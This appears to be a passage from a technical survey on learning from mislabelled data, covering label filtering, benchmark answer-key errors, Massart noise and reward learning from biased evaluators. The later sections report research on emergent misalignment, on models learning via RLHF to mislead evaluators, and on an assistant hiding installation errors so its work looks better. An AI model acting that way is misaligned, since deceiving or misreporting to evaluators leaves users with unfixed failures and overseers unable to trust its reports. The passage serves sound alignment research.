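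Researchers also use small-loss selection when fine-tuning language models, that is, training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) warn of the same vicious cycle when the first selection is inaccurate. Their method, Delora, separates selection from the final training. It adds two small sets of trainable weights to the model, and steers one towards memorising correct labels and the other towards memorising wrong ones. Comparing the two gives a threshold for each example, which removes the need for a fixed loss cutoff. The model then trains on the selected examples. Yuan and colleagues report that this worked on text classification with artificial and real errors.

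### Finding wrong labels

The fourth approach is to look for wrong labels before the final training. In the 1990s, Brodley and Friedl built filters by training several learners on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. Removing every example that most learners misclassified caught more errors, while removing only those that all learners misclassified kept more correctly labeled examples.

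*Confident Learning* (2019) refines this by using the learner's probabilities and estimating how often each class is mistaken for each of the others. The probabilities for each example must come from a network that did not train on it, since a network that has memorised a label will predict that label even if it is wrong. The table gives these probabilities for eight plants.

| Plant | Label | Probability of "diseased" | Probability of "healthy" | Counted as |
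|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diseased | 0.95 | 0.05 | diseased |
| 2 | diseased | 0.90 | 0.10 | diseased |
| 3 | diseased | 0.85 | 0.15 | diseased |
| 4 | diseased | 0.10 | 0.90 | healthy |
| 5 | healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 | healthy |
| 6 | healthy | 0.10 | 0.90 | healthy |
| 7 | healthy | 0.60 | 0.40 | neither |
| 8 | healthy | 0.85 | 0.15 | diseased |

Each class has its own threshold, which is the average probability the network gives that class across the examples labelled with it. For "diseased" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70, and for "healthy" it is 0.60. A plant counts as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. Plants 4 and 8 each count as members of the class they are not labelled with. The network also gives "diseased" the higher probability for plant 7, but 0.60 is below 0.70, so the method leaves this plant out of the count. Separate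 thresholds help when a network is generally less sure of one class than another.

One of the four "diseased" labels therefore seems wrong, as does one of the three "healthy" labels that the method counted. Scaling the second error rate up to all four "healthy" labels gives 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 errors, for an estimated total of 2.33 wrong labels out of eight, or 29%. The method then flags about that many examples, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability compared with the most probable alternative. Here it flags plants 4 and 8.

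### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The table shows five of the ten test sets.

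| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Wrong according to the workers | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (images) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.1% |

The average error rate over all ten sets was 3.3%. This is a lower limit, since nobody checked most of the unflagged examples. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet to about 20%. But in more than half of these cases, the given label was right and a second label also fit. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a wrong label with a clear replacement.

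Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their order on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, was first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic errors. The way the images were selected may explain part of the reversal, because a ResNet-50 proposed the replacement labels, which favours similar networks.

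Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random to see when the overall ranking of models would change. Once the share of originally mislabelled images had risen from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 outperformed ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Wrong answer keys are still common in the tests that developers use to compare language models. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, contain errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. A model checked each of the test's 1,047 answers five times and marked 26.6% of them as suspicious at least four times.

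*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces label errors in benchmarks to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous questions and labels that developers copied unchanged from older datasets. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of answering each question correctly depends on it. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Of the questions that Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

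Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions and a model answers about 98% correctly, the model will seem to fail on about 7%, and about five of those seven percentage points come from errors in the key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) similarly argues that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of the leading systems when their scores are within a point of each other.

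Label errors in a test often leave the ranking of models intact. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, mostly ones that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models in the study had missed. After a second reviewer was told to defend the keys, 125 objections remained. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. Among 94 missed questions on which at least eight models gave the same answer, the audit rejected the key for 59. Some of these keys may still be right, since models can share mistakes, as Kohli's panel did.

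How many errors an audit finds also depends on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Of 450 flagged pairs, one model confirmed errors in 191, but all three models in the study agreed on only 38. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image tests, models missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found.

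Confident learning does worse when many labels are wrong in the same way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the method found at most 23% of the wrong labels in a set of scanned documents, because the model had learned the errors as if they were correct.

### Rare examples that look like errors

Like pruning and NTGrowth, all four approaches can mistake a correct label on an unusual example for an error. For example, when Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, it wrongly flagged a view from an aeroplane's cockpit and a close-up of part of a sewing machine. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

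Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants have random wrong labels, and ten others have a rare form of the disease that looks like good health. Early in training, all 60 have large losses, and suppose the losses are similar in the two groups. If the learner drops the 50 plants with the largest losses, it will drop about eight of the ten rare ones. Its accuracy may still rise, because most of the wrong labels are gone and the rare form makes up only 1% of the crop. A grower who looks only at overall accuracy will not notice that the learner can no longer recognise this form.

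The other methods have the same difficulty. Early stopping may end training before the network has learned the rare form. DivideMix keeps the images of the rare plants but is likely to replace their labels with "healthy". Loss correction keeps the labels but gives them little weight. If a plant seems 5% likely to be diseased and a fifth of all labels are wrong, the label "diseased" raises the probability to just 17%.

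*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarises Vitaly Feldman's argument that one reason memorisation can be useful is that it preserves rare cases. Many datasets contain a large share of examples whose features occur only once, and a network must memorise these to get similar cases right later. But a network that does this will also memorise wrong labels, because a single label isn't enough to distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one.

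More labels can help show whether a label is wrong. In the example of the plant that seems 5% likely to be diseased, three independent labels of "diseased" raise the probability to 77%. Northcutt and colleagues therefore recommend using confident learning to choose which examples people should check first, not to delete examples automatically. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, models flagged 363 doubtful labels, and people reviewed them, changing 211 and keeping 152.

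## Label errors that follow a pattern

Collecting more labels for a plant that is hard to identify helps much less if something about the plant, such as its yellow leaves, misleads every labeller. How much a model can learn from such labels depends on what the error rate varies with and whether the rate exceeds one half for any kind of example.

### What the error rate depends on

Frénay and Verleysen divided label noise into three classes, which Frénay and Kabán summarise. Statistical work on missing data inspired the scheme and its names.

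| Class | The error rate depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise completely at random | nothing | The assistant hits the wrong key for one plant in ten |
| Noise at random | the true class | The pathologist misses a fifth of diseased plants, whatever they look like |
| Noise not at random | the features as well | The pathologist calls thirsty yellow plants diseased |

The second class is class-conditional noise and the third is example-dependent noise. Random label errors belong to the first class and systematic ones to the second or third. A teacher's wrong labels can belong to any of the three. The scheme leaves out errors that don't affect labels, such as a biased sample or a lesson made up of severe cases. A faulty instrument matters here only if it produces the labels. Suppose a laboratory calls a plant diseased when its virus count reaches 100, but the counter reads 5 too high.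 Every plant with a true count of 95 to 99 then gets the wrong label, and no other plant does.

Frénay and Kabán wrote in 2014 that it was unclear when each class of label noise was the most realistic. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes some evidence from a statistical test that the label errors in Clothing1M, a dataset of shopping photographs, depend on the image.

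Example-dependent noise can be mild or severe. A careful pathologist might mislabel 5% of clear cases and 30% of faint ones, but most labels for each kind of plant would still be right. By contrast, the pathologist with the mistaken belief mislabels every thirsty yellow plant.

### When a wrong rule fits better

In a 1982 book, Vladimir Vapnik studied labels whose error rate varies from example to example. He showed that with enough data, a learner can come close to the rule that disagrees with the labels least often. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird point out that this rule may not be the target rule, and illustrate this with a case that has only two kinds of example, a and b.

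Suppose a and b are two kinds of plant, both diseased. Kind a makes up 10% of the crop, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Kind b makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The wrong rule in the table classifies kind a as healthy.

| Rule | Disagreements on a | Disagreements on b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds are diseased (true) | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432 | 0.492 |
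| Only b is diseased (wrong) | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432 | 0.472 |

The average noise rate is 49.2%, which is below one half, but the wrong rule fits better. More data will make the learner more certain to choose it. The noise on kind b doesn't affect the outcome, because it adds the same amount to both totals. If every label for kind b were correct, the average noise rate would be only 6%, and the wrong rule would still fit better, with a total of 0.04 against 0.06 for the right rule.

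The problem disappears if the error rate is below one half for every kind of plant and is the same for diseased and healthy plants of that kind. Let p be the share of plants with certain features that are really diseased, and f the rate at which their labels flip. The share labelled "diseased" is

q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p),

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

Since 1 − 2f is positive, q is above one half exactly when p is. The most common label is therefore the most common true class, even if f varies from plant to plant in an unknown way. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, along with a limit on the harm from an imperfect fit. If a rule's error rate on the noisy labels is one percentage point above the lowest possible, its error rate on the true labels is at most 1/(1 −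 2f_max) points above the lowest possible, where f_max is the highest flip rate. If f_max is 40%, the limit is five points.

The noise leaves only the threshold of one half unchanged. Suppose the grower wants to spray every plant whose chance of disease is above 20%. By the formula for q, the grower should spray when the share of "diseased" labels is above 26% if f is 10%, but above 44% if f is 40%. The grower therefore needs to know f for each kind of plant to choose the right threshold.

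Menon and colleagues also warn that the result assumes a learner that can represent any rule. For example, 100 yellow plants might include 60 that have faint spots and are diseased, and 40 that have no spots and are healthy. If the labels are wrong for 40% of the spotted plants and right for all the others, 36 plants are labelled "diseased" and 64 "healthy". A learner that can use the spots will classify all 100 plants correctly. But a learner whose rules can only use leaf colour has to give every plant the same answer. It will choose "healthy", the more common label, which is wrong for 60 plants, when "diseased" would be wrong for only 40.

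Noise reduces the spotted plants' influence on the learner's choice, and multiplying each label by 1/(1 − 2f) restores it. Each spotted plant's label then counts five times, so the totals become 180 for "diseased" and 160 for "healthy", and the learner chooses correctly. But this correction again requires knowing f.

### Massart noise

In Massart noise, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, the error rate varies from example to example but never exceeds some limit η below one half. It is equivalent to Sloan's malicious misclassification, so if the target rule is among the candidates, it still disagrees with the labels least often. The number of examples needed grows at a moderate rate with the number of features, but finding the rule in a reasonable time is difficult.

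Most of this research concerns halfspaces. A halfspace multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "diseased" if the total reaches a threshold. With two features, the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Since the 1990s, there have been fast methods for learning halfspaces when all labels flip at the same rate. They use the known effect of noise on an average, as in Kearns's correction, which divides by 1 − 2η. Massart noise can flip some labels at higher rates than others, so there is no single factor to divide by.

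Sloan asked in 1988 whether a fast method existed for learning with Massart noise, and Avrim Blum highlighted the problem in a 2003 tutorial. For three decades, nobody had a fast method even for very modest goals. For example, it was unknown whether a learner could quickly find a rule with 49% error for an "A or B or C" condition when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a fast algorithm whose error is at most η + ε, where η is the maximum chance that a label is wrong and ε is any small margin the user chooses. In this example, the error would be about 1%.

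The algorithm scores a boundary using each plant's distance from it. If a plant's label disagrees with the boundary, the plant costs 1 − λ times its distance, and if the label agrees, the plant earns λ times its distance. The constant λ is close to η. If labels at some point disagree with the boundary at rate r, the average cost there is

r(1 − λ) × distance − (1 − r)λ × distance = (r − λ) × distance.

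For the true boundary, r is never above η, so its total cost is negative when λ is slightly above η. The boundary with the lowest cost must therefore also have a negative total. It may still misclassify many plants near it. But if the labels disagreed with it at a rate of λ or more beyond every distance, its total could not be negative. So beyond some distance, they must disagree with it at a rate below λ.

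The algorithm finds such a distance from the data, uses the boundary to classify the plants farther than that from it, and repeats this on the remaining plants. The result is a list of boundaries to try in order, each applying only to plants far enough from it. The list disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the labels.

The weakness of this guarantee is that η is the highest error rate, not the average. Suppose the labels for 1% of plants are wrong 30% of the time and all other labels are right. The true rule disagrees with 0.3% of the labels, but the guarantee allows 30%.

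Later results suggest that no fast algorithm can do much better in general. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) proved that no efficient learner restricted to statistical queries can guarantee an error below η, even if nearly all examples have no noise and the rest have noise rate η. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extended this limit, up to a constant factor, to all fast algorithms, assuming that a problem called learning with errors is hard. That problem, which resembles the noisy parity problem, is to tell linear equations with a hidden solution and small random errors from purely random numbers.

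The proof converts the numbers into labelled examples. If there is a hidden solution, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise. Otherwise, they are almost unrelated to the features. A fast learner with a low enough error would do well only in the first case, so it would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

These limits apply to the least favourable distributions of examples. For features spread evenly over a sphere, fast algorithms come close to the error of the true rule. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) deals with features that follow a bell curve, and adds a test of whether the data meet its assumptions. Data that meet them will probably pass, and if the data pass, the learner's error will probably be close to the best possible. The running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features as the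 required accuracy increases.

### Many explanations for the same labels

The error rates are much harder to find than the best rule. Suppose 30% of plants with certain features have the label "diseased". It could be that 30% of these plants are diseased and every label is correct, that none are diseased and 30% are mislabeled, or that all are diseased and 70% are mislabeled. All three explanations fit the labels equally well.

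| Plants really diseased | Diseased plants labelled "healthy" | Healthy plants labelled "diseased" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 70% | – |

More plants of this kind will give a more precise estimate of the 30% but will not show which row is true. Under class-conditional noise, other kinds of plant help, because the same two error rates apply to all kinds and can be estimated from a group of clear cases. If each kind has its own rates, data on the other kinds doesn't help determine the rates for this one. Example-dependent noise is therefore not identifiable from one label per example without further assumptions. Frénay and Kabán cite a model of survey errors with infinitely many equally good solutions, and note that choosing among them requires prior information.

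*Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) assumes that for each example, both classes have the same error rate. The method therefore estimates only one value per example, instead of a table of rates, and uses it to correct the loss. It worked on images, sound and tables of data, with both neural networks and decision trees. Under this assumption, the share of diseased plants in the example above could be anything from 0% to 30%, so "healthy" is the right answer whatever the exact share. But the assumption rules out the last two rows of the table, and it does not fit a pathologist who mislabels healthy yellow plants but never diseased ones.

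Other methods assume more about where errors come from. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes an approach that treats an image as a combination of parts. Each part has its own table of error rates, and the image's table is a mixture of these. This helps if, say, a certain kind of leaf leads people to misjudge every plant that has it. Menon and colleagues analyse noise that is highest near the boundary between the classes, as one would expect if people mostly make mistakes on hard cases. Under some further conditions, a learner can then rank plants correctly from most to least likely to be diseased. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a hidden factor affects one part of the input but not another, and uses both parts to approximate the error rates.

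The noisy labels alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions. A grower can choose between them by finding out how the errors arose, or by testing a few plants of each kind in a laboratory. Several labels per plant also help, but only if the labellers' errors are independent.

Even exact error rates don't fully solve the problem for neural networks. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested the forward correction with the true error rates. Accuracy rose at first, but in long training it fell to the level of a network without correction. This happens because the correction is right on average over many labels, while each image has only one. Suppose both error rates are 20% and a plant has the label "diseased". If the network gives disease a probability of 0.9, the correction converts this to a probability of 0.74 for the label, and the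 loss is 0.30. Raising the network's probability to 1 lowers the loss to 0.22, so training still favours memorising the label, even if the label is wrong.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) similarly concludes that loss correction is likely to help with examples that occur often in the training data but has a substantial chance of failing on rare ones.

### Errors made by people

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial errors, because they need to know which labels are wrong. Some generate example-dependent errors by copying the mistakes of a partly trained network. Li and Zhu object that this imitates networks' mistakes rather than people's.

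CIFAR-10N contains human labeling errors on images whose correct labels are known. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created it for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by having three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. This gives three sets of labels, each wrong for 17% to 18% of images. Taking the majority label for each image lowers the error rate to 9%. Another version, called "worst", uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which makes 40% of its labels wrong. The table shows test accuracy.

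| Method | Majority label (9% wrong) | One worker (17% wrong) | Worst label (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 88.2% | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching | 91.2% | 90.3% | 83.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% |

Methods developed on artificial noise still helped, and DivideMix remained far ahead. But forward correction gained only about two points over ordinary training, compared with eight in Han and colleagues' test with 20% evenly spread noise. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that forward correction assumes the same error rates for every image in a class, which DivideMix does not.

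The workers' errors also overlapped. At least one worker was wrong on 40% of images, compared with about 44% if their errors had been independent. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised the human errors faster than artificial ones with the same rates of confusion between classes. This may be because people mislabel a cat as a dog when it looks like a dog, so the wrong label fits a pattern the network is already learning.

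CIFAR-10N is still a fairly easy test. Most people recognise its classes, such as cats and lorries, and even its worst set of labels was right for 60% of images. It does not show how well these methods would work if nearly all the labellers shared a mistaken belief.

### Wrong answers that change a language model

In a simple classifier, a consistent labeling error usually affects the mislabeled examples and others like them. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that learns to tell vehicles from animals after a faulty script marked all five cars in the training data as animals. It then classifies new cars as animals too. Correcting one of the five labels makes no difference, but correcting several does.

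Language models can generalise from consistent errors much more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance stating that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's share was about 6%. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers and could make mistakes, so the percentages are inexact, but the difference from the original model is large.

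Two control experiments help to identify the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. A second model was fine-tuned on answers with the same flaws as in the main experiment, but the user had asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers either. Its training answers did what the user wanted, while those in the main experiment harmed an unsuspecting user. The model in the main experiment had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such answers, as well as about how to write code.

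The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. When *Nature* published the original experiments in January 2026, the highest share of misaligned answers across the models tested had reached about 50%.

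The share of wrong answers matters too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, mixed correct and incorrect advice in different proportions. Broad misalignment appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers were wrong, depending on the subject. With only 5% wrong answers, the tests found no misaligned behaviour, but a pattern of activity inside the model that the researchers linked to toxic characters was already stronger. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested GPT-4o with 10% to 90% correct answers in coding, finance, health and law. With 10% to 25% wrong answers, the model became much worse at the task itself, and it performed well consistently only when at least half the answers were correct.

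Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became misaligned generally. That solution achieved a low loss with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable. A learner that looks for a common cause behind thousands of wrong answers on one subject may therefore find a cause that extends well beyond that subject.

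This also suggests supplying a narrower explanation during training as a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues added to the training examples a request for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The trained model showed much less misalignment when tested without the request. The method requires knowing what is wrong with the data, though not which answers are affected. The OpenAI team also repaired a model already trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring misaligned answers back to zero in their tests.

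## People whose judgments are systematically wrong

The OpenAI team could repair its model with examples of secure code because the team knew what good code looked like. For many tasks, nobody can write down what a good result is, so developers have a learner infer it from what people do and choose. But people make systematic errors, and a learner can mistake those errors for people's goals.

### From choices to rewards

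In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task, such as driving, and the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the person's actions. A reward function scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. Chatbot developers mostly use comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators see two answers and pick the one they think is better. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

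Both methods need an assumption about how people's goals lead to their choices. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. For two options A and B, this gives

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B))).

With β = 1, the model predicts that people choose the better option 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher, 95% if it is 3 higher and 99.3% if it is 5 higher. Mistakes in the model are therefore random and become rarer as the difference in reward grows.

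Suppose a chatbot gives a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one to a question about a medicine, and the correct answer is worth 1 more. Evaluators who fit the model will pick the correct answer 73% of the time. The learner can recover the gap in worth from this percentage, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Its estimate will typically be off by 0.23 after 100 choices and by 0.02 after 10,000, so it can learn the gap accurately even though more than a quarter of the choices are wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine all the rewards except for a constant added to every one, which doesn't affect what is best.

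Suppose the evaluators consistently overrate long answers, as if length were worth 2. The long, wrong answer then seems better by 1, and they choose it 73% of the time. A learner starts out undecided about whether the short answer is better by 1 or the long one is. Each choice of the long answer multiplies the odds in its favour by e, about 2.7, and each choice of the short one divides them by e. The odds will typically be about 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer after ten comparisons, and about 10²⁰ to 1 after 100.

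Real evaluators make systematic errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were wordy, assertive or flattering.

### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

More varied comparisons would let the learner measure the habit. If some correct answers are long and some wrong ones short, it can learn that correctness adds 1 to an answer's appeal and length adds 2. But it still can't tell whether the evaluators want long answers or overrate them by mistake, because several explanations predict exactly the same choices.

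| What the evaluators want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Correct answers of any length | They overrate length by 2 |
| Correct answers, and long ones even more | They make only random slips |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit |
| Wrong answers, and short ones even more | They tend to pick what they want least |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine their reward function. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does,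 there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the assistant's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Such a program also contains everything needed to compute the person's behaviour, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can then turn the behaviour into one of three absurd explanations:

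- The person has no goals, and the planner simply reproduces the behaviour.
- The person plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

So no explanation can be much simpler than these three. Reversing both the true reward function and the planner also adds only a few lines, so the opposite of the person's real goals is about as simple as the real ones.

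Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The tie between real and opposite goals holds without it, but depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation.

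People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a learner needs some of those assumptions too.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

One modest assumption is that people act roughly in line with their goals, which rules out an evaluator who tends to pick what they want least. Another is that people make the same errors in similar tasks, including some in which the learner knows their goal. If evaluators are paid only for picking correct answers but still favour longer answers, their preference for length is an error in that task, and the learner can correct for it in similar ones.

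Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It would avoid this mistake if it knew how people underestimate the time they need.

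Their simulated demonstrators each moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Each type also had a noisy version that made random slips. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned and then inferred their goals. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by acting on the inferred goals, averaged over all twelve types of demonstrator.

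| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known goals | 90% |
| Learned planner and goals together, starting from perfect planning | about 86% |
| Learned planner and goals together, without that start | about 0% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the learner achieved nothing without some assumption about rationality or some known goals. Learning the bias was better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was a poor substitute for an exact planner. With perfect demonstrators, it obtained 87% of the maximum reward, compared with 98% for the exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and that learners would need some knowledge of specific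 human biases as well as data.

A learner's model of people can also be wrong in ways that do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best behaviour as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. But it is certain to rank all other behaviours correctly only if its model is wrong about nothing except β.

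Suppose there are three answers: an excellent short one worth 3, a mediocre short one worth 1 and a long, wrong one worth 0, which evaluators overrate by 1.5. The evaluators choose the excellent answer 74% of the time, the wrong one 16% and the mediocre one 10%. The learner correctly ranks the excellent answer first but ranks the wrong one above the mediocre one, so if the chatbot can't produce the excellent answer, it will give the wrong one. In the earlier example, where evaluators overrated length by 2, even the learner's top choice was wrong.

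A learner's errors about time are more serious. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour if the learner is wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to. Suppose someone can have a prize worth 6 today or one worth 10 tomorrow, and values tomorrow's prizes at half their worth. Tomorrow's prize then seems worth 5, so with β = 1 they choose today's prize 73% of the time. A learner that knows today's prize is worth 6 but assumes they discount by only 10% will infer that tomorrow's is worth 5.6. It will choose the smaller prize for this person even when both are available at once. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct behaviour, but their analysis does not cover that case.

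If the learner knows a person's bias, the person's errors can even help it infer their goal. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever their goal, so the learner can't tell what the goal is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value most, so the learner can see which one it is.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

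An evaluator with sound goals and no odd habits can still mislead a learner by missing faults. Lang and colleagues analyse an assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts fail. The assistant can hide the error message, which lowers the value of a failure to −6 because the user then doesn't know what to repair. If the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried, and so values the outcome at −3, the average of −6 and 0.

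| What the assistant does | Real average value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the right-hand column, so the assistant learns to hide errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

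Evaluators can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends each weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that when evaluators have a partial view with no randomness in it, and RLHF produces behaviour that is not the best possible, that behaviour makes them overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, or sacrifices real value to make them underestimate the results less, or both.

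The learner can correct for evaluators' partial view if it knows what they believe when they see each log. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a learner with this knowledge found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the choices were consistent with more than one reward function. In practice, nobody has a complete account of an evaluator's beliefs.

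### More convincing, but no more correct

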